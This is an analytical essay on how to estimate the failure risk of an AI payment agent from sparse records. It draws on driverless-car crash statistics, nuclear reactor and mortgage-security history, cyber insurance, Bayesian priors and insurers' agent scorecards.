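*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were as safe as human drivers. Americans suffered 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles by 2016.

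Rates of more common events take much less driving to test. A fleet could show that it matches the human rate of reported injuries by driving 3.9 million miles without one, and the human rate of reported crashes by driving 1.6 million miles without one. Kalra and Paddock also considered fleets that cause some deaths, since no fleet is perfect. Estimating the death rate to within 20% requires about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. If a fleet's death rate were 20% below the human rate, it would have to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing the difference.

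*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that such calculations use the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The inaccuracy matters little at 11 billion miles, where we would expect about 99 deaths, but it matters more if the cars are much safer. For cars that are 80% safer, RAND's formula gives 177 million miles, which is too low, because even a record with no deaths would take 275 million. An exact calculation gives about 580 million.

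The same arithmetic applies to the payment agent. If human clerks misdirect one payment in 100,000, showing that the agent is 20% better would take about 12 million payments, or 34 years. If the agent is 80% better, about 630,000 payments would probably be enough, or less than two years' worth. A short record can therefore support the claim that an agent is far better than people, but not that it is slightly better.

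### What 271 million driverless miles support

Waymo, which operates the largest driverless fleet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas. We estimate from its figures that its cars had about 183 crashes with a reported injury, compared with about 1,024 expected for human drivers over the same distance. They had about three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with 58 expected, a reduction of 95% (95% interval roughly 85% to 99%, if we treat the human rate as known).

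The table shows how these estimates settled as Waymo's mileage grew. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* gives the figure for 56 million miles, and Waymo published the figures for 170 million and 220 million miles. The table also shows roughly how many serious crashes each figure implies, using the latest human rate of 0.21 per million miles.

| Driverless miles | Fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers | Implied number of serious-injury crashes | Fewer crashes with any injury |
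|---|---|---|---|
| 56 million | 85% | 2 | not given |
| 170 million | 92% | 3 | 82% |
| 220 million | 94% | 3 | 82% |
| 271 million | 95% | 3 | 82% |

The estimate for all injuries barely changed because it is based on many crashes. The estimate for serious injuries improved mainly because the fleet drove another 100 million miles with few or no new cases. Some recent cases may still be missing, since Waymo classifies serious injuries from police reports, which it does not always have when it publishes. The first estimate for serious injuries was based on only about two crashes, so its 95% interval was wide, from 39% to 98%. The latest figure falls inside that range, so the early estimate was sound only when read with its interval.

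An independent study also found fewer crashes, but with large differences between cities. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, from IIHS, a safety institute funded by insurers, found 64 crashes serious enough to report to police in about 50 million driverless miles. The crash rate was 68% below the human rate overall, 76% below in Phoenix and 35% below in San Francisco, but 4% above in Austin, where the cars had driven few miles. An operator who pooled an agent's records from several customers could miss similar differences between them.

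### Too few miles to judge deaths

Waymo acknowledges that it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths. Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* (2026) counts three fatal collisions involving Waymo cars by late August, none of which was considered the Waymo's fault. In two, someone ran into an empty Waymo from behind. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) describes the third, which happened in Dallas in August, after the period covered by Waymo's latest data.

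At the national rate in RAND's report, human drivers would have had about three deaths in 271 million miles. Waymo had two fatal collisions in that distance, which puts the upper confidence bound on its rate at 2.3 per 100 million miles, more than twice the human rate. Other drivers caused both collisions, and excluding them lowers the bound to 1.1, almost exactly the human rate. But the human rate includes people killed by someone else's mistake, so excluding such deaths only for Waymo would be unfair. Counting all three collisions, Waymo would need a total of about 711 million miles without a fourth to show that it was no worse than the national average. At about four million miles a week, that would take roughly two more years.

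The comparison is also rough. The national rate includes motorways and country roads, and it counts deaths rather than the vehicles involved, which makes a fleet whose crashes often involve another car look worse. Still, it shows why we can't infer a 95% fall in deaths from a 95% fall in serious injuries. The "serious injury" category includes deaths, so as many as two of the three crashes behind the 95% figure may have been fatal.

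### Faults shared by a whole fleet

A low crash rate doesn't rule out a dangerous fault that every car shares. In late 2025, Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses with flashing red lights. It finished updating the fleet in November, but the US road safety regulator later began investigating whether the update had worked. According to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, the regulator said most of the incidents had occurred after the fix.

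A second recall followed in June 2026. *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) reports that cars had driven past closed ramps into construction sites. Waymo had already suspended its motorway service in May to fix the problem. *Data*, a news report on the company's record in Phoenix, notes that federal crash data showed no incidents there related to motorway construction. An operator in Phoenix could not have learned of the fault from those data.

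AI agents resemble driverless cars in that many copies share the same software, but agents are harder to assess. A car crash is usually obvious, and US companies must report crashes involving their automated driving systems to the regulator. Driverless cars can also be compared with human drivers, whose record covers trillions of miles, whereas few companies know how often their clerks misdirect payments. Waymo pools miles from all its software releases because dividing them would leave too few for each. Pooling is more reasonable for a car that does the same job after every update than for an agent whose owner may give it new tools and permissions.

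### Nuclear reactors

Before 1979, no large commercial power reactor had suffered a major core melt, so analysts had to estimate the risk indirectly. The Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, examined two reactors in detail. Its analysts listed events that could start an accident, such as a broken pipe, and worked out which pumps, valves and operators would have to fail for the core to melt. They combined the failure rates to estimate about one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years.

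The world's commercial reactors have since accumulated roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so the estimate implies about one core melt. Large-scale core melts occurred at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. Fukushima involved three reactors, so the total to compare with the estimate is three or five, depending on whether Fukushima counts as one event or three.

| What we count | Approximate reactor-years | Core melts | Observed rate | Chance of at least this many if the 1975 estimate was right |
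|---|---|---|---|---|
| US reactors | 5,000 | 1 | 1 in 5,000 | 22% |
| Accidents worldwide | 20,000 | 3 | 1 in 6,700 | 8% |
| Reactors worldwide | 20,000 | 5 | 1 in 4,000 | 0.4% |

The record contradicts the estimate when counted by reactor, but only suggests that the estimate was too low when counted by accident. The second row is the better test of the estimate because one tsunami disabled all three Fukushima reactors, so they were not independent trials. The third row is closer to what an insurer of all the reactors would care about. People also disagree about which accidents to count. The 1975 study did not cover Chernobyl's design, and including smaller partial melts, such as the one at the Fermi 1 reactor in Michigan in 1966, would raise the observed rate.

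Insurers were more pessimistic. Trout and colleagues report that insurers expected a serious incident about once in 400 reactor-years, and that a later study found this to be the right order of magnitude. They compare this with a government estimate of 1 in 20,000, the same figure as in the 1975 study. But the two estimates may not describe the same event. One core melt per 400 reactor-years would have meant about 50 core melts by now, far more than have occurred. The insurers' figure can be right only if "serious incident" includes much milder events, or if the figure applies mainly to the early years.

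The risk itself also changed. After Three Mile Island, reactor operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants and pool data on incidents, and insurers gave discounts for good results. Trout and colleagues say that serious incidents then became much rarer. An estimate from the 1970s could therefore have been right at the time and too high 20 years later.

Combining the risks of separate parts is harder for an AI agent than for a reactor. Engineers can test a valve thousands of times and know what it does in a reactor, but *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) points out that AI developers have no comparable blueprint of how a model works inside. An operator could still use the method for the software around the model. For example, it could estimate how often the payment agent accepts a false invoice, how often the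 duplicate check misses it, and how often the bank fails to stop the transfer. Multiplying these rates would underestimate the risk if one forged supplier record could get past all three checks.

Touzet and colleagues also reviewed aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines. They found that all these industries, like nuclear power, combine probability estimates with firm guarantees against unacceptable events. For the payment agent, a limit enforced by separate software would be such a guarantee.

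### Mortgage securities

A mortgage-backed security passes on the payments from a pool of home loans. Its issuer divides it into slices called tranches. The lowest tranche absorbs the first losses, so investors in the highest lose money only if a large share of borrowers default. A collateralised debt obligation, or CDO, repeats the process with the riskier tranches of many such securities. Before 2008, rating agencies gave the top tranches of many CDOs their highest rating, triple-A.

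*Rating agencies vs AI*, a comment article in the financial publication GlobalCapital, recalls that agencies rated new financial products highly because their parts had performed well in the past. Because mortgages had a safe record, nobody raised the alarm when lenders became less careful about whom they lent to. GlobalCapital admits that one of its own articles in 2007 was mostly enthusiastic about CDOs.

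Standard & Poor's estimated that a triple-A collateralized debt obligation had a 0.12% chance of defaulting within five years. According to Nate Silver's book *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), about 28% of them defaulted, more than 200 times the estimate.

Wrong assumptions about correlation can cause an error this large even when the estimate for each loan is nearly right. Suppose a pool contains 100 loans, each with a 5% chance of defaulting in a year, and the top tranche loses money only if more than 20 default. If the loans default independently, this happens about once in 50 million years. Now suppose house prices have a 1 in 20 chance of falling across the country each year. When they fall, 40% of the loans default, and otherwise about 3% do. The average loan still has about a 5% chance of default, but the top tranche now loses money about once in 20 years.

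There is a 60% chance that ten years would pass without a national fall in prices. An analyst with only those years of data would see a default rate of about 3%. The estimated risk would be too low by more than a third for a single loan and, if the analyst assumed that defaults were independent, by a factor of roughly ten billion for the top tranche. Data on more loans from the same ten years would not help, because prices were rising throughout.

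A reinsurer (a company that insures insurers) would face the same problem if it agreed to pay only when more than 20 of 100 insured payment agents caused a loss in the same year. Its risk would depend almost entirely on events that affect many agents at once, such as a faulty model update. However, an operator can stop an agent or change its model within minutes of discovering a fault, whereas a lender can't withdraw a 30-year loan when house prices fall.

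### Cyber insurance

Insurers began selling cover for hacking and data theft with few claims to guide them. For *Content analysis of cyber insurance policies* (2019), Romanosky and colleagues read the pricing documents insurers had filed with US state regulators. Some insurers had looked at competitors' prices or adapted figures from other kinds of liability insurance. They typically set a base price by the customer's size and adjusted it for the customer's industry and security.

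Insurers also learned slowly because they kept their claims data to themselves. Trout and colleagues report that major insurers did not set up a shared data company, CyberAcuView, until 2021. By then, a surge in ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment, had caused premiums to jump in 2020 and 2021. Trout and colleagues think insurers could have softened the surge by requiring basic protections earlier, such as a second proof of identity at login. They say competition discouraged this, because an insurer that demanded more security risked losing customers to one that didn't.

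Past claims were a poor guide because criminals had found a more profitable way to use the same weaknesses. A company that held little personal data might once have seemed low-risk, but it could still lose weeks of work if criminals locked its files. A new kind of invoice fraud could change the payment agent's risk just as abruptly.

Cyber insurers remain cautious even after years of experience. They pass on about half of their cyber premiums to reinsurers, and their policies cover only 28% of the losses in an average breach among insured businesses. Estimates of total cyber losses still conflict. Trout and colleagues put them in the tens of trillions of dollars, against $16 billion in annual premiums, but also cite estimates that insurance covers 1% to 10% of them. If insurers pay out no more than they collect, coverage of at least 1% would mean total losses of at most $1.6 trillion, so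 both figures can't be right for the same year.

### Lookalike distributions

In all these cases, people used the history of something similar to fill gaps in their own data. Perrier proposes doing this deliberately for AI with a lookalike distribution, a loss distribution borrowed from a comparable process until enough data exist on the AI system itself. One version, described earlier, adds a small chance of an extreme failure to the borrowed distribution. In the other, the analyst first assumes that the AI system behaves exactly like the process it replaces. The analyst then re-estimates the distribution as data arrive, tests whether its shape still fits, and switches to one with a heavier tail if it doesn't.

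Perrier illustrates the approach with an invented delivery business that uses AI for some or all of three stages: forecasting demand, picking goods in a warehouse and delivering them. Perrier links the stages in two ways. The first uses a copula to join the three stages' distributions with chosen correlations. The second uses a Markov chain, in which the business moves between normal operation, minor failure and major failure with a set probability for each move. The table compares the business without AI and with AI at every stage, in arbitrary units of cost or time.

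| Measure | Copula, no AI | Copula, full AI | Markov chain, no AI | Markov chain, full AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 13.0 | 11.8 | 39.6 | 43.9 |
| 95% quantile | 42.8 | 30.6 | 91.4 | 166.6 |
| Average of the worst 5% | 50.5 | 63.1 | 129.8 | 210.8 |

AI makes the worst outcomes worse in both models, but largely because Perrier chose to give the AI stages a small chance of extreme failure. The models' other results differ, with AI lowering the 95% quantile by 29% in the copula model and raising it by 82% in the Markov chain model. Perrier used a Gaussian copula, which analysts also used for collateralized debt obligations before 2008. It treats the most extreme outcomes as nearly independent unless the correlation is perfect, so it can badly understate the chance that everything fails at once.

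The example also shows how easily an invented tail can be wrong. Perrier gives the AI forecaster a 2% chance of an extreme error, drawn from a distribution with an average of 3.74. But its ordinary errors have a standard deviation of 10, so their average size is about 8, and the "extreme" errors are usually smaller.

Updating the distribution works well for common outcomes but not for the tail. If the payment agent has a 1 in 100,000 chance of an extreme loss on each payment, there is a 41% chance that 90,000 payments would include none. A test of whether the borrowed distribution fits could then compare only the ordinary payments, so it would find nothing wrong. The agent's clean record can lower the estimated frequency of losses, but it doesn't change the borrowed estimate of their size.

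### When borrowed history misled

The four cases show which parts of a loss distribution are safest to borrow.

| Case | Borrowed history | How it compared with later experience |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless cars | Crashes by human drivers | Too pessimistic about injuries, no warning of faults shared by the fleet |
| Nuclear reactors | Failure rates of parts | Probably too optimistic, especially about several reactors failing together |
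| Mortgage securities | Defaults in years of rising house prices | Far too optimistic about the top tranches |
| Cyber insurance | Other liability insurance and earlier claims | Poor guide once criminals turned to ransomware |

Human driving was the most useful of these histories, because driverless cars face the same roads and many of the same hazards. But an insurer could not have reduced every human crash rate by the same percentage. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than expected from human drivers, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. Rear-end crashes made up about a sixth of the injury crashes expected from human drivers and nearly half of Waymo's. If AI agents also reduce some kinds of error more than others, the average size of the losses they cause could be very different from that of losses caused by human staff.

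The mortgage and reactor cases suggest borrowing the frequency of ordinary, separate failures but estimating failures with a shared cause another way. The payment agent's company could use its clerks' past errors to estimate how much a misdirected payment usually costs. Those errors would be almost no help in estimating the risk of a model update that misdirects hundreds of payments overnight, because clerks don't all start making the same mistake on the same day. The company would have to estimate how often such updates happen from its provider's history, and their cost from its own payment limits and how long it would take to notice the problem.

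The borrowed history should also include some bad years. An analyst who had used mortgage data from the 1930s, when many American homeowners defaulted, would have had fewer loans to study, and less similar ones, but would have better understood what happens when house prices fall everywhere. For the payment agent, one year in which a fraud gang targeted the company's suppliers may be a better guide to tail risk than five quiet years of clerks' errors.

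## Combining the evidence into one estimate

The payment agent's 90 clean days rule out high failure rates but barely distinguish between low ones. The company will usually have other evidence, such as how often clerks misdirected payments, how the agent did in tests, and how similar agents have performed elsewhere. Bayesian statistics can combine this prior evidence with the 90-day record into one estimate and show how much each contributes.

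### A prior worth a number of days

The standard tool for rare failures is the gamma–Poisson model. It assumes that failures occur at a constant rate of λ per day, so that their number follows a Poisson distribution. A gamma distribution describes how plausible each value of λ is before the record comes in. It has a shape *a* and a weight of *b* days, and its average is *a*/*b*. After *x* failures in *T* days, the expected failure rate is

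(*a* + *x*)/(*b* + *T*)

The prior therefore acts like an earlier record of *a* failures in *b* days. Averaging over all plausible rates gives the chance of at least one failure in the next *H* days:

1 − ((*b* + *T*)/(*b* + *T* + *H*))^(*a* + *x*)

The flat-prior formula used earlier is the case *a* = 1, *b* = 0.

Suppose the company expects 0.005 failures a day, or one every 200 days. It might base this estimate on its clerks' errors, which would make the prior a lookalike distribution in Perrier's sense. The company must still decide how much weight to give it. The table compares a loose prior, worth 100 days of experience, with a firm prior, worth 400.

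| | Loose prior (*a* = 0.5, *b* = 100) | Firm prior (*a* = 2, *b* = 400) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures per day before the record | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Expected failures per day after 90 clean days | 0.0026 | 0.0041 |
| Chance of a failure in the next 30 days | 7% | 11% |
| Chance of a failure in the next year | 41% | 67% |

The firm prior raises the estimated risk from 7% to 11% over a month and from 41% to 67% over a year. The risk is about 1.6 times as high in both cases, but the difference is 4 percentage points over a month and 26 over a year. A manager would probably treat 7% and 11% alike, whereas an insurer could make different decisions at 41% and 67%.

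Over a month, the chance of a failure is close to 30 times the expected daily rate, so little else about the prior matters. Over a year, the spread of plausible rates matters too. If the company knew the rate was exactly 0.0026 a day, the yearly chance would be 62%. The loose prior gives only 41% because it leaves a substantial chance that the agent hardly ever fails. It also leaves some chance that the agent will fail several times, so the expected number of failures in the year is still 0.96. An insurer that pays for every failure should base its premium on that number, not on the 41%.

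The two priors would still disagree after a much longer record without a failure. At three years, they would give yearly risks of 12% and 35%, which differ by a larger factor than the current estimates. But if the agent had failed once in its 90 days, the estimates would nearly agree, at 80% with the loose prior and 81% with the firm one.

### Credibility weighting

Actuaries have long used the same calculation under another name. In OpenActTexts' *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory*, a textbook chapter, an insurer estimates a customer's losses as a weighted average of the customer's own record and the average for similar customers. The weight on the customer's own record, its credibility, is

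*Z* = *n*/(*n* + *K*)

where *n* is the number of observations. *K* is the average variance within one customer's record divided by the variance between customers' true averages. In the gamma–Poisson model these variances are *a*/*b* and *a*/*b*², so *K* equals *b*, and the weight on the record is *T*/(*b* + *T*). The payment agent's 90 days get a weight of 47% with the loose prior and 18% with the firm one. According to *Credible means are exact Bayesian for exponential families*, Bailey and Mayerson showed in the 1950s that the actuaries' formula is exactly Bayesian in this and several other models.

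The choice between the two priors therefore depends partly on how much failure rates differ among similar agents. The loose prior implies a standard deviation of 1.4 times the average rate, and the firm prior implies 0.7 times. An insurer with claims from many payment agents could measure this variation. An insurer without such data has to rely on judgment, and OpenActTexts notes that insurers sometimes choose *K* that way. A smaller *K* makes the estimate respond faster to new experience but also makes it less stable.

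All this concerns only how often the agent fails, so the company still has to estimate severity separately.

### Discounting an older version's record

If the company replaced the agent's model on day 60, it could count the first 60 days in full, ignore them, or give them partial weight. The power prior, which Ibrahim and Chen proposed in 2000, does the last by raising the likelihood of the old data to a power between 0 and 1 (*From priors to performance*, 2026). In the gamma–Poisson model, this means multiplying the old failures and the old days by that power. With a power of one half, the first 60 days count as 30, and the whole 90-day record counts as 60.

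| Weight on the first 60 days | Value of the record | Loose prior: 30 days | Loose prior: one year | Firm prior: 30 days | Firm prior: one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 days | 7% | 41% | 11% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 60 days | 8% | 45% | 12% | 69% |
| 0 | 30 days | 10% | 49% | 13% | 71% |

The discount affects the estimate much less here than the prior does. Reducing the weight from full to zero raises the estimated yearly risk by about 7 percentage points with the loose prior and 4 with the firm one.

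Other corrections to the record fit into the same formula. If failures take 60 days on average to be discovered, the 90 days of record count as about 43 days, and the loose prior gives a 9% chance of failure for the month and 47% for the year.

### Justifying the discount

A weight of one half sounds reasonable, but the company should be able to say why it isn't 0.2 or 0.9. Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, derives the weight that gives the best predictions on average:

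*d*/(2*N*₀*D* + *d*)

Here *N*₀ is the number of old observations and *d* is the number of unknown quantities, which is one for a failure rate. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the two versions differ per observation. The old record is never worth more than *d*/(2*D*) new observations, however long it is.

Suppose the old version misdirected one payment in 200,000. If the new version fails twice as often, the formula gives the 60,000 old payments a weight of 84%. The weight falls to 50% if the new version fails about four times as often, and to 20% if it fails ten times as often. In the tenfold case, even a decade of old payments would count only as much as about 15 days of new ones.

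The formula can only be a rough guide for this agent. Reznik derived it for large samples, but we would expect only 0.3 failures in 60,000 payments at that rate. It is also designed to make predictions accurate on average, whereas a cautious assessor would worry more about underestimating the risk. And it requires knowing how much the versions differ, which the company is unsure about. But Reznik finds that an order-of-magnitude estimate of *D* is enough, because moderate errors in the weight reduce accuracy only slightly. Giving full weight to a large old record that doesn't match the new system, though, can be far worse than ignoring it.

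Some methods estimate the weight from the data by comparing the old results with the new ones. The payment agent has no failures in either period, so there is almost nothing to compare.

Near misses would be more informative. Suppose 13 of the agent's 20 near misses came in the first 60 days and 7 in the last 30. The daily rate barely changed, and a 95% interval for the ratio of the new rate to the old runs from about 0.4 to 2.7. If the failure rate changed in the same proportion, a weight of one half would be cautious. But the rate of errors that get past every check may have changed by a different proportion.

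Better still, the company could run the new version on the 60,000 old invoices without letting it send money. Where it proposes the same amount to the same account as the old version did, the old outcome still applies, so staff would need to check only the differences. This would justify a high weight for ordinary invoices, but not for kinds of invoice missing from the first 60 days.

Future changes affect the yearly estimate even more. Suppose the company replaces the model again in 90 days, and the next model's failure rate is drawn from the prior independently of the current model's rate. The chance of a failure in the coming year then rises from 41% to 57% with the loose prior and from 67% to 75% with the firm one. The estimate for the next 30 days stays the same.

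### The least favourable prior

A gamma distribution assigns a plausibility to every possible failure rate, but nobody knows enough about a new agent to do that reliably. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, argue that a complete prior adds assumptions its user cannot justify, which can strongly affect the result when there are few or no failures. They use conservative Bayesian inference, a method that researchers including Bishop, Povyakalo, Strigini and Zhao have developed for safety-critical systems. The assessor states only a few beliefs, and the method uses whichever prior consistent with them gives the least favourable answer.

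Zhao, Salako and colleagues applied this to the 275 million miles without a death that RAND calculated for driverless cars. An assessor who is 90% confident beforehand that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers needs 69 million such miles to be 95% confident that they are at least as safe. An assessor who starts out only 10% confident that they are 100 times safer needs 476 million.

For the payment agent, let *θ* be the assessor's confidence that the failure rate is no higher than a target *ε*. To test the claim that the rate is at most *p* after *n* clean payments, the least favourable prior puts probability *θ* exactly at *ε* and the rest just above *p*. An agent just above *p* breaks the claim, but is as likely to have produced the clean record as any agent that breaks it. The confidence in the claim is then

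*θ*e^(−*εn*)/(*θ*e^(−*εn*) + (1 − *θ*)e^(−*pn*))

The table applies this to 90,000 clean payments and a target of one failure per million. The last two columns use a different least favourable prior, the one that makes a future failure as likely as possible.

| Prior confidence that the agent meets the target | Failure rate not exceeded, with 95% confidence | Highest chance of a failure in 30 days | Highest chance of a failure in a year |
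|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 in 107,000 | 4% | 34% |
| 50% | 1 in 30,000 | 10% | 53% |
| 10% | 1 in 17,000 | 29% | 84% |

An assessor who gives even odds that the agent meets the target gets almost the same bound as the rule of three. The 90% row gives lower risks than either gamma prior because it starts from a much more favourable belief. The method is conservative only about what the assessor leaves unstated, so if the 90% belief is unjustified, the whole row is too optimistic.

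The worst prior depends on the question, and Zhao, Salako and colleagues warn that using the worst prior for one question to answer another can produce unjustified optimism. They also show that, with this one belief, no failure-free record can support a failure rate below the target.

Such caution can greatly increase the amount of testing required. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculated how many clean runs it takes to show a 99% chance that software will handle its next 46 requests. A uniform prior requires 4,602. When they kept only the probabilities that this prior gives to three ranges of failure rates, and assumed the worst within each range, the number rose to 46,861. The uniform prior's smooth shape within those ranges accounts for the difference of more than 40,000 runs.

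They also show that, with only one stated belief of the kind in the table, a single failure would reduce the guaranteed chance of another clean month to zero, however many payments had gone well. The assessor would then have to justify further beliefs, such as a limit on how bad the agent could be if it missed the target.

### A new version that is probably no worse

Conservative inference can also replace the power prior. The assessor states how confident they are that the new version is no worse than the old one, instead of choosing a weight for the old data. In the driverless-car example, suppose the old version drove its 69 million miles without a death. Zhao, Salako and colleagues find that the new version needs another 19 million miles without a death if the assessor is 99% confident that it is no worse, and 170 million if they are 80% confident. The second figure is higher than the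 old version's 69 million because the assessor began with a strong belief that the old version met the safety target, but their only belief about the new version is a less certain comparison with the old one.

In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) study a car that stays the same while its surroundings change from winter to summer. In their example, the share of difficult driving situations falls from 14% to 9%, which they use to support 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous. A thousand clean winter situations then replace about 120 summer ones, a weight of 12%. The benefit levels off as the winter record grows, because more winter driving can't remove the doubt about whether summer is different.

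They leave changes to the software itself for later work, but the payment agent's company could use the same kind of argument when its invoices change. It would have reason to think the risk won't rise if it expects fewer new suppliers and fewer changed bank accounts next quarter than last, but not if it plans to expand into a new country.

### Approving one period at a time

An assessor can approve the agent for a short period and then reassess it, rather than rely on a yearly estimate. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes this reasoning for aircraft. An aircraft type may eventually make hundreds of millions of flights, but tests before certification might cover only about a thousand. Regulators could never get enough evidence for the type's whole life, but they need confidence only in, say, the first six months, when few aircraft are flying. Six clean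 months then support approval of a larger fleet for the next six. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) reports that Bishop and colleagues have formalised this as "confidence bootstrapping", which ties each stage of deployment to a conservative estimate for a limited period ahead.

With the loose prior, the payment agent's risk of failure is 7% for the next 30 days. If no failure occurs in that time, the risk falls to 6% for the following 30. Over twelve such periods, the chance of at least one failure is 41%, whether the company renews its approval every 30 days or approves the agent once for the year. Renewing every 30 days lets the company stop or change the agent if near misses increase, and limit early losses by starting with small payments to established suppliers.

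### Expert judgment

Someone still has to choose the prior, and the choice is easier to discuss in ordinary terms. The loose and firm priors have the same average, but the loose prior gives a 19% chance that the agent would fail less than once in ten years, while the firm prior gives 0.6%. The company could ask people who know the agent which figure is closer to their view.

Experts' views about bad agents are much less useful for choosing between the loose and firm priors. The loose prior gives a 5% chance that the agent fails more often than once in 52 days, and the firm prior gives the same chance that it fails more often than once in 84 days. Few experts could distinguish between these two rates, yet the priors lead to yearly risks of 41% and 67%, respectively.

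Touzet and colleagues recommend structured methods for collecting expert judgment, with calibration and explicit uncertainty ranges. Calibration means checking experts' probabilities against known outcomes. If events that an expert called 10% likely happened 30% of the time, that expert's estimates need correcting. The payment agent's staff could practise by forecasting near misses, which occur about once every four or five days. Poor forecasts would be a reason to widen their ranges, though accurate ones would not prove that the staff could judge one-in-a-million events.

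### Counting the same evidence twice

Bayesian updating assumes that the prior doesn't already include the record. An assessor who has watched the agent work for 90 days can easily violate this assumption. If the assessor adjusts the loose prior to match the clean record and then updates it on the same 90 days, the record counts as 180 days. The monthly risk falls from 7% to 5% and the yearly risk from 41% to 34%, without any new evidence. To avoid this, the assessor should write down the prior before seeing the record, or get one from someone who hasn't seen it.

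Separate pieces of evidence can also overlap. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the agent has a serious flaw, and that a flawed agent would pass a vendor's fraud test 20% of the time. One pass lowers the chance of a flaw to 2.2%. If the company runs its own test with the same pass rate, and the two tests are independent, a second pass lowers it to 0.4%. But if both tests use the same kinds of forged invoice, a flawed agent that passed one would pass the other, so the chance stays at 2.2%. The same problem arose in Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues' example, where multiplying two probabilities left out a common cause. Touzet and colleagues find that public work on measuring AI risk tends to overlook such dependence.

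The prior may share a source with the record. If the company bases the prior on other customers' copies of the same agent, it should count their experience as fewer days than they logged, because copies that share a model can fail together.

### Whether the number hides a guess

A critic could object that "41%" looks like a measurement when much of it is a guess. The prior mean came from clerks, its weight from judgment, and the discount from an argument about how much a new model resembles an old one. Calculating the estimate to two digits doesn't make these inputs more certain, and a board that sees only the final figure may trust it too much.

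This is a good argument against reporting a single number, but leaving out the calculation wouldn't remove the guesses. A manager who approves the agent after 90 clean days has also judged its failure rate without saying so. When the inputs are explicit, others can change them and see how the estimate changes. Salako and Muhammad describe this as a test of robustness, where the gap between the highest and lowest results shows how much the uncertain inputs matter.

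Across the two priors and the three weights on old data, the payment agent's risk ranges from 7% to 13% for the next 30 days and from 41% to 71% for the next year. A manager willing to accept a 15% risk for the month would approve the agent under all of these estimates. An insurer that would lose money if the yearly risk exceeded 50% would have no clear answer, and would know that this was due to the choice of prior. It could then look for data on how much similar agents differ instead of debating how much to discount the first 60 days.

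Both priors have the same mean, so every figure in the range is too low if the company's staff misdirected payments far less often than a new agent would. Quadrupling the mean to 0.02 failures a day and keeping the loose prior's weight of 100 days gives risks of 25% for the month and 88% for the year. A sensitivity test should therefore include at least one prior that the agent's supporters consider too pessimistic.

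## How agents are rated and insured today

Raters and insurers rarely have enough data for such a calculation, so they judge most agents from documents and questionnaires. Trout and colleagues suggest that an underwriter ask whether an agent recommends actions or carries them out, how closely people oversee it, and how the company tests changes and records near misses. In *Insurance of Agentic AI*, Zhu (2026) treats the agent's autonomy as one of the main things to rate because it affects both the frequency and size of losses.

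Applicants often answer such questions wrongly because they misunderstand them or want a lower premium. A certificate from an outside auditor is better evidence, but its value depends on the standard the auditor uses. Trout and colleagues compared how four standards deal with hallucination, in which a model invents facts. AIUC-1 prescribes specific safeguards and requires the agent to pass outside tests. A framework from the US standards institute NIST only recommends safeguards, and STAR for AI covers hallucination only under a general rule about checking outputs. ISO 42001 doesn't mention hallucination. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which maintains AIUC-1 and sells insurance for agents, so the company would gain if insurers adopted AIUC-1.

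Underwriters may also be too confident in their customers. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's of London thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In a separate Deloitte survey, only one business in five reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents. Underwriters may have chosen better-run customers than average, though Trout and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole gap. The gap of about 30 percentage points is a warning sign, but it doesn't measure the underwriters' error, because the surveys asked different questions and a company can manage its chatbots adequately without a mature system for agents.

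### A scorecard applied to the payment agent

The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* gives an agent 1, 2 or 3 points on each of twelve dimensions. The table shows one reasonable way to score the payment agent.

| Dimension | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 2 | Staff can step in but don't approve each payment |
| Decision scope | 1 | Each decision concerns one invoice |
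| Temporal coupling | 1 | One payment doesn't lead to the next |
| Action authority | 3 | The agent carries out whole transactions |
| System reach | 3 | It sends instructions to an outside bank |
| Blast radius | 2 | Most mistakes affect one department |
| Persistence | 1 | It starts afresh with each invoice |
| Reversibility | 2 | The company can recover some payments |
| Control authority | 1 | It supervises no other agents |
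| Data sensitivity | 2 | Suppliers' bank details are confidential |
| Aggregation risk | 1 | It doesn't combine data across tasks |
| Data egress paths | 1 | It can send out only payment instructions |

The total is 20 and the average is 1.67, but a single score of 3 puts an agent in Tier 3, the high-risk tier. For this tier, the framework recommends outside validation, continuous monitoring and reporting to regulators, and says the board may need to approve the agent.

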